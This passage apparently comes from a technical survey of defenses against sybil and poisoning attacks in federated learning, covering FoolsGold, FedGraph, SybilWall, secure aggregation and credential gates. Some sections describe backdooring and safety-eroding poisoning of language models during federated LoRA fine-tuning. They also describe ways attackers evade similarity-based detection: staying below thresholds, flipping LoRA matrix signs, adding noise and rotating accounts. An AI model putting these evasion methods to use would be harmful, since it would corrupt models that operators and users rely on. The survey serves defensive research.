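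STAR-FL also worked when three attackers split the trigger among them, with attack success rates of 3.2% on the clothing images and 5.1% on CIFAR-10. In another test, the attackers added random noise, poisoned every round and used several triggers, and the rates stayed below 5%. Tabassum and Wu don't state how strong the noise was or how well these attacks did without a defense. Both tests used IID data. On non-IID data (Dirichlet parameter 0.5) with the ordinary backdoor, the rate rose to 20.1% on the clothing images and 13.0% on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell to 42.7%.

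The other design, *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), is for clients that jointly fine-tune a language model by training a small set of added parameters, about 17 million for a model with 6.7 billion. The server builds a graph of the clients, linking two if their updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8. It then describes each client by three numbers: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to the rest of the graph. A clustering algorithm looks for a group with similar numbers that contains more than half of all clients, and the server ignores the clients outside it.

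The graph records which clients are similar without treating similarity as evidence of an attack. Suppose six honest clients have nearly the same data and are all linked to one another, and four attackers form a separate linked group. Each honest client then has five links and each attacker has three. The server keeps the honest clients because they are the majority, even though they are as similar to one another as the attackers are.

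Chen and colleagues tested FedGraph with ten clients, up to four of them malicious, and five kinds of backdoor. On a task where the trigger makes the model respond negatively, FedGraph identified 95.5% of malicious clients and wrongly excluded 2.3% of honest ones. Two earlier filters found fewer than a quarter of the malicious clients and excluded about half of the honest ones. At a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, FedGraph's detection rate fell to 85.3%. For one of the five backdoors, it identified only 56.3% of malicious clients and excluded 15% of honest ones.

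Chen and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. It was about 353 with FedGraph and above 100,000 with plain averaging and the two earlier filters. Language models of this size normally score in the tens or lower, so the training may have damaged all of these models. The graph also depends on a fixed threshold, so it has the same weakness to noise as Wan and colleagues' filter. If attackers keep their similarity to each other just below the threshold of 0.8, the graph doesn't link them. It doesn't link honest clients with diverse data either, so the server can't tell the two groups apart. Chen and colleagues did not test this.

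*RoseAgg* (2024) introduced a defense for cases where many clients collude. It first limits updates that are unusually large or that point in similar directions. It then compresses the updates to their main components and extracts one that is plausibly clean. The server scores each client against this component and uses the scores as weights. The paper tested the defense against seven attacks on four datasets. Limiting similar updates first should make it harder for sybils to influence the extracted component, but sybils that vary their updates might avoid the limit and still skew the component.

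### Comparing clients without a server

All these defenses rely on a server that receives every update in a round. Decentralized learning has no server. Each participant, or node, trains its own model, sends it to a few neighbors and averages the models it receives. An attacker can place one sybil next to each honest node, so that no node receives models from two sybils to compare.

SybilWall, which Werthenbach and Pouwelse presented in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, addresses this by having nodes pass histories along. In every round, a node sends each neighbor its own history and one that it has received from elsewhere. It picks the second at random, with each extra step of distance from the originating node cutting the odds by 55%. The originating node signs its history so nobody can alter it on the way. Each node then runs a version of FoolsGold on all the histories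 it holds. It uses those of distant nodes only for comparison and averages only its direct neighbors' models. It always gives its own model full weight, since that model is certain to be honest.

The histories are sums of whole models rather than updates, because other nodes can't check which model a node started from. A sybil could claim a different starting model each time, so the same poisoned model would look like a new update. SybilWall's use of whole models depends on the assumption that all sybils start from the same model, because the attacker lacks the resources to train each one separately. Werthenbach and Pouwelse say this assumption would fail for click farms, which have many devices.

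The SybilWall experiments used 99 honest nodes, each with at most eight neighbors, and four image datasets with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. When honest nodes had an average of four connections to sybils, SybilWall and FoolsGold seemed unaffected, while most other methods failed. With an average of one, SybilWall stopped label flipping and had the highest accuracy of the methods tested. A backdoor still became gradually more effective over 1,450 rounds, though more slowly than under several alternatives. Honest nodes could stop training before then, but they would need to know when to stop.

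On MNIST, attacks on SybilWall became less successful as the attacker added connections, because nearby nodes were more likely to learn of two matching histories. An attacker therefore does better with a few sybils that are far apart than with many. SybilWall can't stop a single attacker. Werthenbach and Pouwelse tried adding the median or a Krum filter, and each made attacks less successful but also lowered accuracy. They expect that noise in unimportant parameters could disguise sybils from SybilWall too.

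### The designs compared

| Design | What it compares | Rule | Tested attacks | Known or likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONTRA | Update histories | Lowers weight and selection chance when the average of the top $k$ similarities is high | Label flipping, backdoors | Lone attackers; cancelling noise |
| Four-pronged defense | Updates from one round, plus an outlier test | Rejects any client with a match above 0.8 | ALIE, Fall of Empires, label flipping, sign flipping | Sybils just below 0.8; a malicious majority |
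| PRODIGY | Distances between updates, and the spread within each client's nearest group | Multiplies closeness by dissimilarity and drops the $f$ lowest | ALIE, Fall of Empires, label flipping, sign flipping | Sign flipping with non-IID data; a wrong $f$ |
| RoseAgg | Updates with a component judged clean | Limits large or similar updates, then weights clients by credit score | Seven targeted attacks | Sybils that shape the clean component |
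| STAR-FL | Last-layer updates, and each client with its own past | Flags the more uniform cluster and inconsistent clients | Backdoors, including split triggers and added noise | Non-IID data |
| FedGraph | Links between clients with a cosine above 0.8 | Keeps the majority with similar positions in the graph | Five language-model backdoors | Very different client data; sybils just below 0.8 |
| SybilWall | Signed model histories passed between neighbors | Applies a modified FoolsGold at every node | Label flipping, backdoors | Lone attackers; slow backdoors; attackers with ample computing power |

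## What does a real deployment have to provide?

To run FoolsGold, a server must see every client's update, recognize each client from one round to the next, and store and compare all their histories. Many deployments hide individual updates from the server on purpose, and a large deployment may use each client only a few times. An operator that can check who its clients are can also use those checks to keep sybils out, without relying on similarity.

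### Seeing each update

Attackers have used clients' updates to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, and even to reconstruct examples. Secure aggregation prevents this by showing the server only the sum of the updates. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a random vector, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each masked update looks like noise to the server, but the random vectors cancel in the sum.

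Secure aggregation adds masks to the clients' updates that cancel in the sum, just as $z$ cancels when two sybils send $a+z$ and $a-z$. Since every client's update is masked, the server can't learn anything about the clients' data or goals from the cosine between two updates. Fung and colleagues therefore assume that the deployment does not use secure aggregation. Krum and the median also need individual updates, so secure aggregation rules out most defenses against poisoning in their ordinary form.

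*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2026) compares 14 federated learning platforms. Seven support secure aggregation, including four of the nine from industry. Only three list a robust aggregation rule, and none lists FoolsGold by name. Operators don't have to use secure aggregation when a platform supports it, so in many cases they can choose between hiding updates and inspecting them.

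### Comparing updates without seeing them

FoolsGold needs only the cosines between updates. In principle, a server could compute these without reading any update by using homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. *Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) suggests that a cosine is simple enough for this, but the score it discusses compares each client with the combined update, and the paper reports no measured overhead for an encrypted version.

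FoolsGold would need far more computation, because it compares every pair of clients. For the ten simulated hospitals in Tertulino and colleagues' study, with 4,225 parameters, the dot products take about 190,000 multiplications per round. For 10,000 clients and a million parameters, they take 50 trillion, and each multiplication is much slower on encrypted numbers. The method might therefore suit a small consortium, but it is unlikely to suit a network of phones. Someone other than the server would have to hold the decryption key, because a server that could decrypt the cosines could also decrypt the updates. The cosines also reveal something about the data, because two clinics with very similar updates probably have similar patients.

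Group testing avoids comparing individual clients. In FedGT, an earlier method that Xhemrishi and colleagues build on, the server puts clients into overlapping groups and sees only each group's sum. For example, five clients could form three groups: clients 1, 3 and 4; clients 2, 4 and 5; and clients 1, 4 and 5. If only the first group's model performs badly, client 3 is probably malicious, because clients 1 and 4 also belong to groups that did well. If all three groups do badly, the malicious clients could be client 4 alone or both 1 and 2.

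Xhemrishi and colleagues repeated this over many rounds with changing groups. They tried a second method, which scores clients by comparing their groups' results within a round and across neighboring rounds. The table shows how well each method identified seven attackers among 15 clients. The F1 score is 1 if a method flags every attacker and nobody else. The last column is for a cosine test with access to every client's model.

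| Data | Group testing | Group comparison | Cosine test, no secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, Dirichlet parameter 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Skin lesions, non-IID | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.68 |

Group comparison did nearly as well as the cosine test on the IID data and better on both non-IID datasets, even though it has no access to individual updates. With only three attackers, however, the cosine test did better on the skin lesion data, 0.96 to 0.80. Group testing did worse than the cosine test on the skin lesion data even with seven attackers. Unlike FoolsGold, both group methods need test data on the server. They detect clients that make the model worse, so they could miss a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy intact unless the test data contain the trigger. The privacy protection may also weaken late in training, when a client's model barely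 changes between rounds. A server that regroups the clients might then be able to combine several sums and isolate one client's model.

### Recognizing clients from round to round

A large deployment uses only a small sample of its clients in each round. Suppose the server picks 100 of 10,000, so each client takes part in about one round in 100. In the earlier example with noise nine times as strong as the signal, the sybils' weights began to fall after 11 updates and reached zero after 30. At this sampling rate, 30 updates take about 3,000 rounds. It may take even longer, because two sybils will usually have trained on different versions of the model, which makes their histories harder to compare.

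The server also has to keep the histories of clients that are absent from the current round. If 100 of the 10,000 clients are sybils and the server compares only the clients in the current round, it has no other sybil to compare a selected sybil with about 37% of the time.

Sybils can avoid building up a history by leaving and rejoining under new names. With the same noise as before, the histories of two sybils have a cosine similarity of only 0.36 after five updates each, low enough for FoolsGold to give both full weight. An attacker who replaces every account after five updates would never be penalized. If the sybils' updates are less noisy, replacing accounts helps the attacker much less. In most of Fung and colleagues' tests, FoolsGold caught sybils from a single round.

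Turnover among honest clients causes a different problem. Honest clients look more alike as their histories grow, so newcomers appear less suspicious than established clients. In the earlier table of rounds, honest clients with 100 updates had a cosine similarity of 0.46 with one another, which gives them a provisional weight of 0.54. A newcomer with one update would get about 0.95. Rescaling and the logit would then raise the weights to 0.78 for the established clients and 1 for the newcomer.

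Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues mention that some frameworks limit how many new clients can join per round. With a limit of ten, an attacker would need at least 99 rounds to enroll 990 sybils. The limit would also make it harder to keep replacing accounts, but it would slow honest newcomers just as much.

Fung and colleagues also require synchronous rounds, in which all clients start from the same model and the server waits for their updates before changing it. Chen and colleagues describe asynchronous training as widely deployed. In asynchronous training, two updates may differ only because the clients started from different models.

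### Storing and comparing histories

FoolsGold stores one vector for each of $n$ clients and compares every pair of clients, which makes $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. With 10,000 clients and a million compared parameters, it compares 49,995,000 pairs and stores ten billion numbers, which take up 40 GB at four bytes each.

In tests by Fung and colleagues, the algorithm took less than 1.5 seconds per run with 50 clients, which form 1,225 pairs. If the time grew in proportion to the number of pairs, 10,000 clients could take up to 17 hours per round, and longer vectors would take more time. But their code was an unoptimized Python prototype. A modern graphics processor can do the 50 trillion multiplications in seconds if it gets the data fast enough, so memory may be the tighter limit. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* confirmed that the comparison time grows with the square of the number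 of clients, and its timing runs used all the available memory.

The server can reduce this work by reusing cosines from earlier rounds. If only 100 clients take part in a round, only their histories change, so the server has to update about one million pairs instead of 50 million. This doesn't work with FoolsGold's filter for important parameters, because the filter's weights change with the model and affect every pair. Fung and colleagues also point to faster approximate methods, which group vectors by direction and compare only those likely to be close.

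Comparing only the last layer saves the most memory. With the about 5,000 parameters that Fung and colleagues compared for SqueezeNet, 10,000 histories would take 200 MB, instead of 29 GB for the whole model. But the server then can't detect differences or similarities in the rest of the network.

Storing each client's history is harder with language models. *FedSecurity* (2023), a benchmark of attacks and defenses, left FoolsGold out of its language-model tests because of the memory needed to keep results from earlier rounds. Pythia-1B, one of the models it tested, has about a billion parameters, so each client's history would take about 4 GB. The history would not grow with the number of rounds, because FoolsGold needs only a running sum for each client.

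### Tests on language models

Clients that fine-tune a language model together usually train only a small add-on. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product $BA$ is added to some of them. Clients send $A$ and $B$, which reduces traffic and storage. For a model with eight billion parameters, the two matrices can have as few as 3.4 million entries in total, so each history takes 14 MB.

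LoRA complicates the choice of what to compare, because many pairs of matrices have the same product. If one sybil sends $A$ and $B$ and another sends $-A$ and $-B$, both make the same change to the model, but their matrices point in opposite directions. A server that compares the products would catch these sybils, while one that compares the matrices could miss them. Flipping the signs doesn't weaken the attack if the server averages the products. If it averages the matrices separately, the two sybils cancel each other out and the attack fails. FoolsGold usually compares updates to the output layer, but there are none to compare when that layer is frozen.

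Two 2026 tests of FoolsGold on LoRA updates had very different results. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2 (1.2 billion) to sort news articles and questions by topic, with five honest clients and two malicious ones. FoolsGold compared the histories of the clients' updates. On the news articles, with both models, it suppressed both attackers but also gave one honest client almost no weight in most rounds.

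This mistake did little visible harm to accuracy. FoolsGold averaged 88.0% and 89.6% on the news articles, against 89.0% and 91.4% for the paper's own method, which judges each client within groups of similar clients. FoolsGold came second of four defenses in three of the four combinations of model and dataset. The other honest clients presumably had enough articles on the same topics to compensate, but losing a client with a topic no other client had would have mattered more.

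In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous attack on Llama3.1-8B. Three of the ten clients trained the model on harmful answers, while the others used ordinary conversations. The server picked three clients in each of 100 rounds. The table shows how safely the final model answered harmful requests, scored by matching its answers against known patterns. Higher scores are safer. The first two columns name the datasets.

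| Harmful data | Ordinary data | No attack | Plain averaging | FoolsGold | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | LMSYS-Chat | 90.8 | 51.7 | 53.3 | 91.9 |
| BeaverTails | WildChat | 84.8 | 49.4 | 51.5 | 79.4 |
| MaliciousGen | LMSYS-Chat | 90.6 | 52.9 | 51.2 | 92.5 |
| MaliciousGen | WildChat | 82.3 | 48.1 | 46.7 | 79.6 |

FoolsGold made almost no difference. The other six existing defenses did little better, with a top score of 61.7. Client sampling may explain part of FoolsGold's failure. Two or more malicious clients take part together in only 18% of rounds, and 53% of rounds include exactly one. Unless the server also compared clients with those absent from the round, it often had no pair of attackers to find. The attackers may also have trained on different harmful examples, which would make their updates less similar than those of clones.

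The last column is for a version of Tao and colleagues' own defense, a simple classifier that uses the direction of LoRA updates in the model's first layer. Its success suggests that the updates contained information about what the clients were doing, even though comparing clients with one another didn't reveal it. But Tao and colleagues trained the classifier on labelled updates from the same kinds of harmful and ordinary data. It also requires clients to start from the same random LoRA matrices used in its training, and it may not work for another language model.

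### How likely are thousands of sybils?

Chen and colleagues argue that researchers overstate the danger of poisoning by assuming too many malicious clients. They consider 1% to 10% realistic, because breaking into many devices is expensive, and they point out that random selection limits attackers further. If a server picks ten of 100 clients per round, they calculate that an attacker needs 71 of the 100 to have at least four in a round with 99% probability. (The exact figure is 69 if the server can't pick the same client twice.)

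Their argument about cost applies to compromised devices, but fake clients running on emulated phones are much cheaper. In a service with 10,000 honest clients, an attacker needs 1,111 fake accounts to make up 10% of all clients and 10,000 to make up half. The share an attacker can reach therefore depends mainly on the cost of registering accounts and passing any checks.

Sybils also let an attacker get around some of the limits of random client selection. Chen and colleagues note that when the server picks 10% of clients each round, a given client has only a 0.001% chance of being picked five rounds in a row. But an attacker with ten accounts among 100 clients has a 13% chance of having at least one picked in each of five rounds, because it doesn't have to be the same account every time.

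Even a small share of attackers can do damage. Chen and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks with 1% to 10% malicious clients, random client selection, varied data and unreliable devices. Several attacks worked well on photographs and text, but results were much less consistent on tables of purchases and hospital records. The distributed backdoor attack, for example, had a high success rate on the purchase data at one share of attackers, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same share. The tests used plain averaging without a defense, so they don't show whether FoolsGold would stop these attacks.

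Mass sybils are plausible mainly with open enrollment, where anyone with the app can join. In a closed consortium, members know each other. Ten hospitals would notice if 15 unknown ones asked to join, so they have more reason to worry about an existing member misbehaving. Open enrollment is also the setting where FoolsGold is hardest to run, because clients are most numerous, come and go, and take part rarely.

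### Checking who takes part

Fung and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could stop sybils with CAPTCHAs or with cryptographic keys tied to individual devices. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* adds that admission checks often create friction or depend on invitations, which can slow adoption. This matters most for software meant to train in the background without bothering anyone.

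Hospitals already have licenses, which makes their identities easier to check. Tertulino and colleagues built a gate that lets only approved hospitals contribute. An issuer, such as a licensing board or health ministry, checks a hospital's documents and approves its digital address. The approvals go into a registry on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers. In every round, each hospital sends the registry a short fingerprint of its update and sends the update itself to the server. The registry rejects fingerprints from unapproved addresses, and the server uses only updates that match an accepted fingerprint, so nobody can submit one update for approval and swap in another.

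The gate rejected all 15,785 fingerprints that sybils submitted during training. The AUC was 0.873 at every share of identical sybils up to 60%, compared with 0.874 without an attack. These results follow from the design. The gate never inspects what an update contains, so disguising the sybils doesn't help. The experiments mainly confirm that the software works as intended.

The gate doesn't protect against hospitals that hold valid credentials. Tertulino and colleagues had the largest one or two of the ten hospitals train on their own records with inverted labels. The table shows the average AUC over three runs.

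| Rule after the gate | One malicious hospital | Two malicious hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.746 | 0.411 |
| Median | 0.894 | 0.893 |

Results varied widely between the runs behind these averages. With one malicious hospital, plain averaging scored 0.886 and 0.874 in two runs but only 0.480 in the third. The attackers had a lot of influence because plain averaging gives large hospitals more weight. The median withstood one or two malicious hospitals because they were a minority of the ten. Tertulino and colleagues did not test FoolsGold behind the gate. It might have detected two malicious hospitals with similar updates, but with only one, there would have been no second malicious update to compare.

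The gate added little to training time in a local test, where registering a fingerprint took 0.05 seconds, about 1% of the five seconds a hospital spent training in each round. On public test networks, confirmation took a median of 10.6 seconds on Ethereum and 1.2 seconds on Arbitrum, a cheaper network built on Ethereum. Tertulino and colleagues estimate that a round with ten hospitals would cost about $28 on Ethereum's main network and $0.14 on Arbitrum, or about $2,800 and $14 for 100 rounds. The estimates assume an Ethereum price of $3,000 and typical fees, both of which vary widely. A larger model doesn't cost more to register because its fingerprint is the same length.

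A consortium that trusts whoever runs the server doesn't need a blockchain. The issuer can give each hospital an ordinary digital certificate, and the server can reject anyone without one. Tertulino and colleagues say this would exclude sybils just as well with almost no overhead. A blockchain would also let every member check which hospitals the issuer approved and whose updates the registry accepted.

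Both versions depend on an honest and careful issuer. If the issuer approves fictitious hospitals, sybils can join again, and the public record only helps members trace the mistake. Someone who stole the signing key could also admit sybils. An open service for phones has no equivalent of a licensing board, so it would have to rely on device keys or account checks, and a determined attacker can buy more devices.

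Checking credentials does not require the server to read anyone's update, so an operator could combine it with secure aggregation. Hospitals could presumably register fingerprints of their masked updates. But the ordinary median would no longer work, so the consortium would have to choose between hiding its members' updates and using the median to defend against a malicious member.
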